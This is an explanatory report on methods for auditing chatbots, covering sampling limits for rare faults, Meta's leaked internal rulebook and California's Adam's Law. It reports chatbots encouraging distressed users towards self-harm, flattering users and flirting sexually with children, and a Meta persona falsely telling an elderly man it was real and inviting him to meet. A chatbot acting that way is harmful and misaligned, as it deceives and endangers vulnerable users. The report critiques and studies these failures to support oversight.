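# Four layers of auditing for conversational AI: what policy review, static audits, production monitoring and forensic benchmarking can and cannot detect

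## The four layers and what it means to detect a fault

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Their answers vary from one run to the next, and no company can list in advance everything a user might type. Checking such a system therefore involves both reading what its makers intended and sampling what it does.

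These checks are usually called audits. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, describe an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or a system and reporting the result to the people concerned. In practice, people use the word more loosely. Miranda Bogen's team at a civil-society group reviewed hundreds of assessment efforts in industry, academia and government. Bogen (2025) reports in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that people use "audit", "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and "impact assessment" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities, so a company can meet a vaguely worded requirement with a formality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want a stricter definition for the most advanced systems, under which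 an outside party checks a developer's claims and practices with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, neither a newspaper that tests a chatbot through its website nor a company that tests its own product has carried out an audit. The looser sense is better for comparing methods, because a method is much the same whoever applies it.

An auditor in the loose sense has four ways to proceed.

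| Layer | What the auditor examines | When | Who can do it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy review | Design documents, behaviour rules and risk assessments, without running the system | Before launch, and whenever the rules change | Company reviewers, hired auditors, regulators; anyone, if the documents become public | Internal documents, ideally staff as well |
| Static audit | One fixed version, at one time, on inputs the auditor has chosen or simulated | Before or after launch | Anyone who can send the system messages | An account or a developer connection |
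| Production monitoring | Real conversations with the deployed system, all of them or a sample | Continuously after launch | Mainly the operator | Conversation logs |
| Forensic benchmarking | A known failure, which the auditor reconstructs, measures and keeps as a test | After an incident | Whoever holds the record, often with the operator's help | The transcript; for an exact replay, also the original version and settings |

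### One chatbot, four checks

Suppose a chatbot usually answers a distressed user with sympathy and a helpline number, but sometimes agrees that things are hopeless and encourages the user to act on that belief.

A policy reviewer reads the company's written rules for the chatbot's behaviour, and its risk assessment if there is one, without needing to use the chatbot. The reviewer looks for a passage that permits the bad reply, or for a missing rule on users in crisis. The reviewer can do this before anyone has used the product, while the design is still easy to change. Getting the documents is harder. Mökander and co-authors ask for the highest level of access for their version of this check, with entry to facilities, paperwork and staff under nondisclosure agreements, and they note that the resulting reports usually stay private. The documents may also be untrue. Brundage and colleagues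 propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

In a static audit, the auditor picks a version of the chatbot, writes or simulates messages from distressed users, sends them, and scores the replies. This requires only black-box access, which means being able to send text and read the output. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists outside researchers, civil-society groups and ordinary users as working at this level, while a company's own staff can also inspect the model's internals and training. Many outsiders use the API, the connection that lets developers' software query a model. The API often lacks the consumer product's settings, so the system tested may differ from the one distressed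 users talk to.

A static audit, as defined here, runs the model, perhaps thousands of times, with the version, date and set of inputs held fixed. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, to the software around it or to users' habits can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. In software engineering, by contrast, static analysis means inspecting code without running it, and *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses "static" in that sense. Such a scan of an office assistant's code might reveal that its email function keeps no structured log, but it cannot guarantee how the program will behave when it runs.

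Production monitoring examines conversations with real users rather than invented ones. Staff may read a sample, or a classifier (a program, often itself a language model, that labels messages) may go through all of them. The operator holds the logs, so outsiders need its consent or legal powers to see them. The US standards institute NIST sorts monitoring after deployment into six categories, from functional performance to large-scale social effects, and a company can do a lot in one category while neglecting another. Conventional software monitoring tracks error rates, response times and whether the service is up. It misses a reply that encourages self-harm, because the reply arrives promptly and without an error code. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) counted public AI incidents and found that 53% of the verifiable ones were silent in this way. Monitoring the content of replies costs more.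 *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates continuous auditing as the option most sensitive to change over time but also the least mature, because it needs monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, and skills that internal audit teams often lack.

Forensic benchmarking starts from one conversation that went wrong. The investigator recovers the transcript, identifies the model version and settings that produced it, and replays it many times from a chosen point to see how often the bad reply recurs. The conversation then becomes a permanent test for later versions. A family or a court can read the transcript without help, but replaying it faithfully requires the original model and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes anything.

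The term "forensic benchmarking" has no settled definition, and neighbouring fields use similar words for other things. *AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks the tools that investigators use on digital evidence. Lenard, Rasin and Wagner (2026) survey databases as sources of evidence, where the requirements include completeness and an unbroken chain of custody. Project FORESIGHT uses "benchmarking" to mean comparing forensic laboratories on measures such as cost per report. *AIFaultBench* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026), which collects 770 real bugs from 105 AI software projects with documented evidence of how to reproduce them, is closest to the sense used here, though it uses a different name.

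There is a little evidence that keeping old failures as tests helps. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied one personal-assistant system over eight weeks and reviewed 15 incidents. The system's governance checks had prevented none of them, while checks written afterwards blocked 13 from recurring. The first result deserves little weight, because an incident that the checks had stopped would never have entered the collection. The second is more informative, although it comes from one system whose owner classified the incidents together with an AI assistant.

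### Four kinds of fault

How well each layer works on the distressed-user problem depends on where the problem comes from.

The fault may come from a bad rule. Say the company's guidelines let the chatbot play along with any plan that the user presents as fiction, and it does. A reviewer can find this rule in an afternoon by reading the guidelines. A tester who scores replies against the same guidelines will pass every one, because they all comply. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give adequate assurance for language models, and bad rules are the plainest reason for that doubt.

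A model may also break a sound rule. Reading the rule will not reveal this, and a single test may not either, because the same message can get a safe reply on one run and a harmful one on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 outputs for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Every model failed at least once, and no temperature eliminated the failures. Failure rates estimated from one or a few runs per prompt were too low.

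A deployment fault occurs when the rule and the tested model are both fine but the product is not. Another team may have changed the system prompt, or a memory feature may carry a user's despair from last month into today's conversation. Real users may also write in ways that no tester imagined. Wu describes a small example in which a software component looked for a registry file in three places, all of them wrong, and fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. The tests passed throughout because whoever wrote them had laid out the test files on the same mistaken assumption. Production monitoring has the best chance of detecting such faults, if it measures the right quantity.

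The remaining kind is harm that builds over many turns. Each reply offers a little agreement or praise and is defensible when read alone, but after three hundred such replies the user holds a belief or plan that no single message produced. A test made of single questions cannot detect this, and a classifier that labels messages one at a time may miss it too, even when the logs contain the whole conversation.

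*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal result for a similar risk, in which an AI agent attempts a dangerous task made up of ordered steps. An auditor tests each step separately, and the agent fails every time. The risk over many attempts then depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. With four steps and ten failed tests at each, the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts. A long conversation is probably closer to the second case, since earlier messages usually stay in the model's context and the user remembers them, but the analogy is loose. Even for agents, the result assumes that success rates in deployment never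 exceed those in the prepared tests, and the audit does not check that assumption.

### How many tests it takes

Rare faults raise a further difficulty, which is arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot gives the bad reply in one conversation with a distressed user. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

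1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a static audit with 1,000 test conversations has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999^1,000) of catching the fault at least once. A million real conversations of the same kind would contain about 100 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives this mismatch as the reason ordinary evaluations, with hundreds or thousands of queries, can miss behaviour that shows up once a model answers billions.

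The same formula also gives an upper bound on the fault rate when *n* tests produce no failures. The highest fault rate *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of no failures satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is therefore about 0.3%.

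| Tests, all clean | Chance of having seen a 1-in-10,000 fault | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Cases per million conversations at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 100 |

The constant depends on the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), a method for estimating counts from sampled records, uses 2.3/*n* for a 90% bound. Sampling alone becomes impractical for very strict targets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion this way would take about three billion runs without a failure.

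Clean tests provide some evidence of safety, but the evidence is weaker when the fault is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, should move someone who is deciding whether a system's harm rate is a given value or half that value. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. For 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only about 1.3. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts less than doubles the odds when the higher rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000. Static audits therefore suit common faults, and it is possible to calculate the point past which making them larger stops being practical.

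All of this assumes that tests are independent, which is often untrue of real test sets. Suppose the fault appears with only one in 5,000 ways of phrasing distress, and then in half of all runs. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A thousand different phrasings, each run once, catch it with the usual 9.5% probability. A hundred phrasings run ten times each also make a thousand tests, but they catch it only about 2% of the time, because the phrasing that triggers it is rarely among the hundred. Auditors therefore need varied prompts to find such a fault, and repeated runs to measure how often a given prompt triggers it.

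Jones and colleagues try to get more out of a small test set by estimating that first quantity, the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, even when no bad output has appeared. They then fit a curve through the ten most dangerous queries and extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, their estimates for dangerous chemical and biological requests came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is useful for deciding whether to worry, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for deciding whether to release. The forecast also relies on test queries and real queries coming from the same source, so it can miss a deployment fault entirely.

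Detection also depends on scoring. If a grader recognises only half of the bad replies, the effective rate is half of *p*, and 1,000 tests catch the 1-in-10,000 fault about 5% of the time. The share of real faults that a check finds is its detection rate. This also limits production monitoring, because the 100 cases in a million conversations still have to be found. Someone who reads 1,000 of those conversations at random again has a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one case. A classifier that covers the whole million with a detection rate of 80% would flag about 80 cases and miss about 20. It would also raise false alarms, and how much of a burden they are depends on the base rate, which is how common the fault is.

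Forensic benchmarking needs fewer samples because it starts from a conversation where the fault has already occurred. If the bad reply recurs in one replay out of ten, 30 replays have about a 96% chance of producing it at least once. Kaur argues that, in testing generally, a procedure that almost always triggers a failure in an unsafe model and almost never in a safe one can yield as much evidence in a single trial as thousands of prompts from a passive benchmark. But the one-in-ten rate applies only to that point in that conversation, and an investigator still does not know how many other users have reached a similar point.

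### Dividing by object instead of by stage

The best-known scheme for auditing language models, proposed by Mökander and colleagues, divides auditing differently, into three layers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) later extended the scheme to systems that produce images, sound and code. Governance audits examine the company's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. Model audits examine properties of the language model, such as robustness and truthfulness, before anyone builds it into a product. Application audits examine the finished product's intended function and its effects on users.

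Governance audits overlap heavily with policy review, and model audits are mostly static, although they also cover training data. The two schemes differ at the application audit, which includes both testing in a simulated environment before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards. A single application audit of the distressed-user chatbot could contain a static audit that found nothing and production monitoring that found a hundred cases. The three-layered scheme divides audits by object to show who is responsible for what, which was a large part of its purpose, since one company often trains a model and many others build on it. Dividing by stage keeps the two results separate and gives the reconstruction of a known failure its own layer. In the three-layered scheme, logs from deployed applications feed back into the redesign of the model, but no layer is for replaying a conversation that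 went wrong.

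## Policy review: Meta's internal rules for its chatbots

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and offers chatbots on all three. On 14 August 2025 the news agency Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz about an internal Meta rulebook that allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both. Anyone with a copy of the rules could have found this fault by reading them, without using a chatbot.

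The rulebook, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Employees and contractors used it to decide which replies were acceptable when building and training the models. It included a warning that the standards did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" output. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that if a reply was acceptable under the standards, staff would leave the model as it was.

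Horwitz also described a sample prompt in which a user who gives an age of eight takes off their shirt and asks what the chatbot thinks. The answer listed as acceptable praises the child's body at length. The stated reason is that a chatbot may describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness". A separate rule forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The sample lines for romantic role play with a minor, also marked acceptable, included physical intimacy.

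Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic. He told Reuters that the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after the agency asked about them. He called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages in place, including those that let chatbots give false information or engage in romantic role play with adults. It declined to provide the revised document.

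Stone's explanation could be true, since a large company can have a sound general policy and a detailed rulebook that contradicts it. But the passage came with a worked example, a written reason and the approval of three departments, which is unusual for a drafting error. Current and former employees also told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded product managers for being too cautious about digital companions. Meta did not comment on that report. Whatever the passage's origin, it probably had the same effect on contractors judging replies, because they consulted the rulebook.

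### Reading the rules step by step

In a policy review, the reviewer first collects every document that governs the chatbot's behaviour and splits it into single rules, each with its examples and exceptions. The examples need as much attention as the rules, since someone judging hundreds of replies will probably match them to examples. At Meta, these documents would have included the rulebook and the general policies that Stone cited. If those policies prohibited what he said they did, a reviewer comparing them with the rulebook would have seen that the two contradicted each other.

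The reviewer then checks whether any of the permissions allows conduct that violates company rules, the law or ordinary decency. This requires a standard from outside the document, such as Meta's rules for human users. Horwitz told Hendrix he was confident that Meta would not allow a person on its platforms to talk to a child in this way. A reviewer who compared each permission with those rules would have flagged the sentence on romantic conversation. At three minutes a page, reviewing 200 pages takes ten hours, and the reviewer can do it before the product has any users.

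Missing rules are harder to find because a reviewer has no text to question. Reuters found no rule in the standards against chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had not fully recovered mentally from a stroke, exchanged messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created. He asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot said she was and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he set out in the dark to catch a train there, fell, and died three days later. Horwitz acknowledged that bad luck played a large part in the fall, but the chatbot's invitation and its claim to be real broke no rule in the document.

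A reviewer can find such gaps by listing users and situations, such as a child, a confused adult or someone who asks whether the chatbot is human, and looking for the rule that covers each. Some entries can come from laws. New York, for instance, had passed a law requiring chatbots to disclose, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, that they are not human.

A rulebook's length is a poor guide to what it covers. Meta's rules had separate entries for three slightly different requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and for one of them offered the alternative of generating a picture of her holding an enormous fish. But they had no entry for a user who sincerely asks "are you real?".

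Conflicts appear when the reviewer reads rules against each other and against their own exceptions. The passages that Reuters described contain several.

| Provision in the standards | What a reviewer would note |
|---|---|
| Chatbots may not describe children under 13 as sexually desirable | The limit ends at 13, the age at which Meta admits users, so the rule as quoted leaves out every minor allowed on the service |
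| Chatbots may not use hate speech, but may demean people on the basis of protected characteristics | The exception cancels much of the rule; one permitted task was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people |
| Chatbots may not give definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend" | The ban catches a form of words; a chatbot could still state that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because no rule required accuracy |
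| Chatbots may write false claims about a living person if they add a disclaimer | Protection depends entirely on readers seeing the disclaimer and on nobody cutting it off when they share the text |

The entry about the eight-year-old is also odd because Meta purportedly keeps children off its platforms, as US senator Edward Markey pointed out in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. A worked example with a child of eight suggests that whoever wrote it expected some children to get in anyway, so the reviewer would next ask what happens when they do.

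The reviewer addresses that question in the last step, by tracing each rule to a control and an owner. A control is anything meant to enforce the rule in the product, such as training data, a filter, an age check or a warning. The owner is the person accountable for it. Meta's rules did not require accuracy, so the visible control against a chatbot misleading someone was a notice at the top of the chat that the messages came from an AI and might be inaccurate or inappropriate. In Wongbandue's chat, the first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the persona's picture, while "AI" appeared below the name in smaller type. A reviewer could have learned all this from the screen designs.

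The document recorded which departments had approved it, but Reuters did not report who was responsible for the passage on children. When several departments approve the same 200-page document, each may assume that another has read the difficult passages.

### Testing against a defective standard

If a tester at Meta had simulated 1,000 conversations with children and scored the replies by the rulebook, every romantic reply within its limits would have passed, and the report would have shown excellent compliance. Running more tests would not have helped, because graders who follow the rulebook don't flag the bad replies it permits. Training has the same problem, since contractors who judge replies by the rulebook have no reason to steer the model away from those replies.

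Meta's handling of fraudulent advertising is a partial example of how much a policy can miss. In autumn 2024, police in Singapore gave the company 146 examples of scams aimed at users there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies, according to internal documents that Reuters reported in November 2025. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation. If the police were right about all 146, even a system that applied the policy perfectly would miss about 112 of them.

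Published compliance figures can have a similar weakness. Meta publishes reports on how common violations of its community standards are. In New Mexico's lawsuit against the company over harm to young users, expert witness Nathaniel Lubin testified that these reports assess Meta's compliance with its own ability to detect problems and leave the real prevalence unknown. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites this testimony in finding the reports insufficient to disclose the risks to young people.

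Testers who judge a chatbot by their own standard rather than the company's can find the behaviour. The Wall Street Journal had reported before the leak that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with teenagers. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie, which invited the reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. However, such tests don't show whether a model that flirts with a teenager is breaking a rule or following one, and the remedies differ. A model that breaks a sound rule needs more training or a filter, but if the rule is bad, the company has to change it first, because further training may otherwise strengthen the behaviour.

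### A rule from a court

New Mexico had filed its lawsuit in December 2023, well before the leak, and most of the case concerned social media features such as recommendations and notifications. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August 2026 that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance and ordered changes to its products.

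A few paragraphs of the judgment deal with chatbots. They refer to an expert's testimony on how adults and adolescents can draw the chatbots into sexualised interactions, but do not mention the leaked standards. Biedscheid observed that Meta had argued at length that adolescents get round its safety tools, yet Meta expressed surprise that people did not use its chatbots as instructed. He found such harmful use "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". On that reasoning, a company will struggle to excuse a missing rule by saying that nobody had thought of the case.

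Under the order, Meta must "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and users under 18 in New Mexico. It must also prohibit and prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a minor. Meta therefore needs both a rule against these interactions and a control that stops them. It must report its progress to the First Judicial District Court twice a year for five years, in filings that go into the case record.

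A policy reviewer would question this rule too, because it works only if Meta knows who is under 18, and the judge described the age checks he adopted as "far from ideal or sufficient". The chatbot paragraphs do not require Meta to tell users that they are talking to a machine, so they would not have helped Wongbandue, who was an adult. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that Meta had no deadline for introducing the measures and intended to appeal.

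### What the documents leave open

Auditors cannot tell from a written rule how often a model follows it. The Reuters stories contain no figure for how many minors had romantic conversations with Meta's chatbots, and one could not have been worked out from the rulebook. The model may have refused most such requests even though the rules permitted them, or gone well past the rules' limits. Stone's admission that enforcement was inconsistent suggests that the chatbots' behaviour differed from the written policy in at least some conversations. Measuring how often and how far it differed requires tests or conversation logs.

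Internal approval did not stop the passage either, and Meta has not explained why. The staff who signed off may have checked for legal exposure without asking whether the conduct was decent, or they may have skimmed. They may also have read the passage and accepted it because the company wanted engaging companions. More careful reading would fix the first two problems. The third calls for a reviewer who does not answer to the product team and can block a launch. An auditor who finds an approval should still ask what the signatory was checking for.

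Outsiders could not have caught the fault earlier because the document was confidential. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called rulebooks of this kind some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies were more open about them. Without a legal duty to assess and audit, outsiders can read them only if the company consents or someone leaks them. The leak covered only the earlier version of Meta's rules. Meta has not released the revised version, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the deleted passages are gone or see what replaced them.

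Later in August 2026, Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and to pay up to $17 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement also gives an independent auditor "expansive access to information and resources" and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. A judge approved it the next day. But neither California's summary nor the list of measures in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) mentions chatbots, so it is uncertain whether the auditor will read Meta's chatbot rules.

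## Audits required by law: California's Adam's Law

A new California law gives outside auditors the right to read documents like Meta's rulebook. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on 10 September 2026. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's three authors, describes it as a comprehensive framework for child safety.

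The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), applies to companion chatbots. California defines these as AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how it is marketed, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. The definition excludes customer service bots, some video game characters, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that a college offers only for education or an employer offers only to its staff.

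An operator (whoever makes the chatbot available in California) must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that excludes everyone under 18 has few duties beyond checking ages and publicly describing how it does so, so most of the duties below fall on operators that admit children.

### The duties, sorted by layer

| Duty | When | Layer | What the law leaves open |
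|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks to children and act on them | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, from July 2027 | Policy review, drawing on static audits | How many tests to run, and of what kind |
| Publish a child safety policy | From July 2027 | Policy review, open to anyone | How much detail to give |
| Run a crisis protocol | From July 2027 | Production monitoring, by implication | What share of children in danger it must find |
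| Try out the safety controls on children and parents | By January 2028, then every two years | Static audit of the interface | What the chatbot itself replies |
| Keep certain records of conversations about self-harm for three years | From July 2027 | Forensic benchmarking | Whether to keep the model version and system prompt |
| Commission an independent audit | By January 2029, then every two years | Mainly policy review | Whether the auditor must test the chatbot or read conversations |

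The risk assessment must summarise "the results of any evaluation" of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must also describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. This rule is useful because developers can tune a model to a public test. But the law sets no minimum number of tests. A company that ran 100 simulated conversations without a failure could report a clean result, although the true failure rate might be as high as 3%.

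An earlier draft required an assessment by July 2027 and again before each new release. The enacted text mentions only new or substantially modified chatbots, so one already on the market apparently needs no assessment until its next substantial modification. Companies update their models often, so this gap should close fairly quickly. But they decide, at least at first, whether an update "materially changes" the chatbot and so counts as substantial.

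Under the crisis protocol, the chatbot must refer a child at risk to a helpline. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Both duties depend on the product recognising the danger during a real conversation, so in practice the operator has to monitor conversations. But the law sets no detection rate, and the stronger duty begins only after the operator determines that such a threat exists. A company could therefore follow its protocol in every case it detects, even if its classifier misses half of these children.

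The law helps forensic work mainly by requiring operators to keep records. An operator must preserve the relevant conversations, in a form that others can use and export, when it has notified a parent of an imminent threat or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Read literally, the law does not impose this duty on an operator that connects the child to a helpline and notifies nobody, unless the operator later learns of such harm. The duty also does not cover the model version and system prompt, which are needed to replay a conversation faithfully.

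Two default settings are relevant to harm that builds over many turns. Unless a parent changes them, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot cannot carry earlier conversations into new ones, with some exceptions possible from the age of 16. An auditor can check these settings in minutes. The law also requires "reasonable measures" against excessive flattery and against encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and those measures are much harder to check.

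### The auditor's task

The law contains two alternative sections on audits, and which one applies depends on Assembly Bill 1405, a separate measure on registering AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that bill became law on 9 September 2026, so the second section should apply if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, as California laws normally do. The first section would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second has no such requirement, although the official digest printed above the law still mentions one.

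Both sections set the same timetable. A chatbot released before 2029 needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, and one released later needs an audit before release. Audits then recur every two years, and another is required before any substantial modification that the company's own risk assessment links to a higher risk for children. Companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year do not need an audit until 2032. Children may therefore use a large company's chatbot for 18 months under the new rules before anyone audits it, and a smaller company's for four and a half years.

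The auditor has to judge whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that satisfy the law. Documents can show whether a company has established a policy. On this point, the law improves on the situation at Meta because it sets a standard from outside the company. It requires measures to stop a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child", so an auditor who read a rulebook permitting romantic role play with minors would see the conflict at once.

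Adherence is harder to establish. For the crisis protocol, the auditor could confirm that a classifier exists, that it triggers the helpline message and that a named manager is responsible for it. But to learn whether the protocol works, the auditor would need to read conversations. A sample of flagged conversations would show how the company handles the cases it finds. Finding the cases it misses requires a sample of unflagged conversations, and that sample has to be large. If the auditor read 3,000 of them and found no child in danger, the rule of three would still allow for up to 1,000 misses per million unflagged conversations.

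As written, the law lets an auditor complete the audit without sending the chatbot a single message. The report must describe the testing behind the operator's safety measures, but this means testing the operator has already done. The law grants access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't mention conversation logs, staff or the model, so an auditor and an operator could disagree about whether logs count as documentation. The operator may also forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.

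AB 1405 offers a partial remedy. A registered auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that went unassessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. An auditor who asked for logs and did not get them would have to say so in the report. But few people will see that entry. The full report goes to the operator, which writes a summary for the Attorney General within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The summary for the Attorney General need not mention gaps in access. A company officer attests that this summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.

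The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy, and must keep it confidential. Public complaints or a death could provide cause. A bad audit finding could too, but only if the audited company includes it in the summary it writes.

### How the audit changed during passage

The version of the bill that legislators debated in early summer would have given the state much more information. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyses the draft of 25 June.

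| Subject | Draft of 25 June 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified release |
| Audit | Every year, starting 180 days after the Attorney General adopts rules for audits | By January 2029, then every two years |
| Full audit report | Goes to the Attorney General automatically | Stays with the operator unless the Attorney General has cause |
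| Public information | Yearly report by the Attorney General on all audits | Each operator's own summary |
| Researchers | Access to anonymised audit data | No access |
| Warning a parent | Within 12 hours, on a substantial risk of any of the four harms | When practicable, on an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm; a helpline connection is an alternative |
| Conversation history | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default; some records kept for three years |

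According to the digests of the bill's successive versions that CalMatters (2026) publishes, legislators first dropped the yearly public report and added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk to minors. They then removed that duty, along with automatic filing of audit reports and punitive damages for injured children. GovBuddy's introduction to the enacted text still describes the yearly assessment and the public report, which is probably why accounts of the law differ.

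One change that helped auditors was dropping the rule that children's conversations be deleted after 48 hours. The rule would have protected children's privacy but destroyed most of the evidence for production monitoring and nearly all of the evidence for forensic work. If a family had discovered a problem after a week, the company would already have deleted the conversations.

Supporters wanted audits because companies had been assessing themselves. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, a civil-society group, told the committee that the draft's audits, incident reports and right to sue would create real accountability for firms that profit from children. An earlier version of California's 2025 chatbot law (California Legislature, *SB 243*) had already included regular independent audits. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure that OpenAI backed and later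 put on hold with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also called for independent audits, with the reports sent to the state. Adam's Law as enacted is weaker than that measure on sending reports to the state.

Industry groups, which had persuaded legislators to remove the audits from the 2025 law, opposed them again. TechNet, a trade association, told the committee that outside audits are costly, expose sensitive technical information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal evaluation does. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that European audit rules had led to continuous, expensive auditing. The Chamber's April letter to senators, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), opposed the bill unless amended but called it an important step in the right direction.

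TechNet's argument about internal evaluation has some merit, because a company's own staff can run far more tests than a visiting auditor and can read the logs whenever they like. But the approval of Meta's rulebook shows what internal review can let through when the reviewers answer to the same management as the product team. An outside auditor is useful mainly as a check on that problem, and a yearly audit would probably not have been twice as useful as one every two years. Even Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults as well, recommended the two-year cycle. The loss of automatic filing seems more serious, because it removed the only reader with legal powers and no commercial stake in the result.

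Other groups thought the bill prohibited too little. A teachers' union asked for a ban on chatbots that simulate affection or friendship with children, and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted California to copy stricter language from a New York bill. The enacted law partly meets these requests, targeting simulated romance and claims of a special relationship but not friendship as such. It also replaces the draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with one on "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The draft had tied it to the aim of keeping users engaged, a definition that industry called subjective. Under the new wording, auditors don't have to guess at motives, but two of them could easily disagree about what is disproportionate.

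### Independence against access

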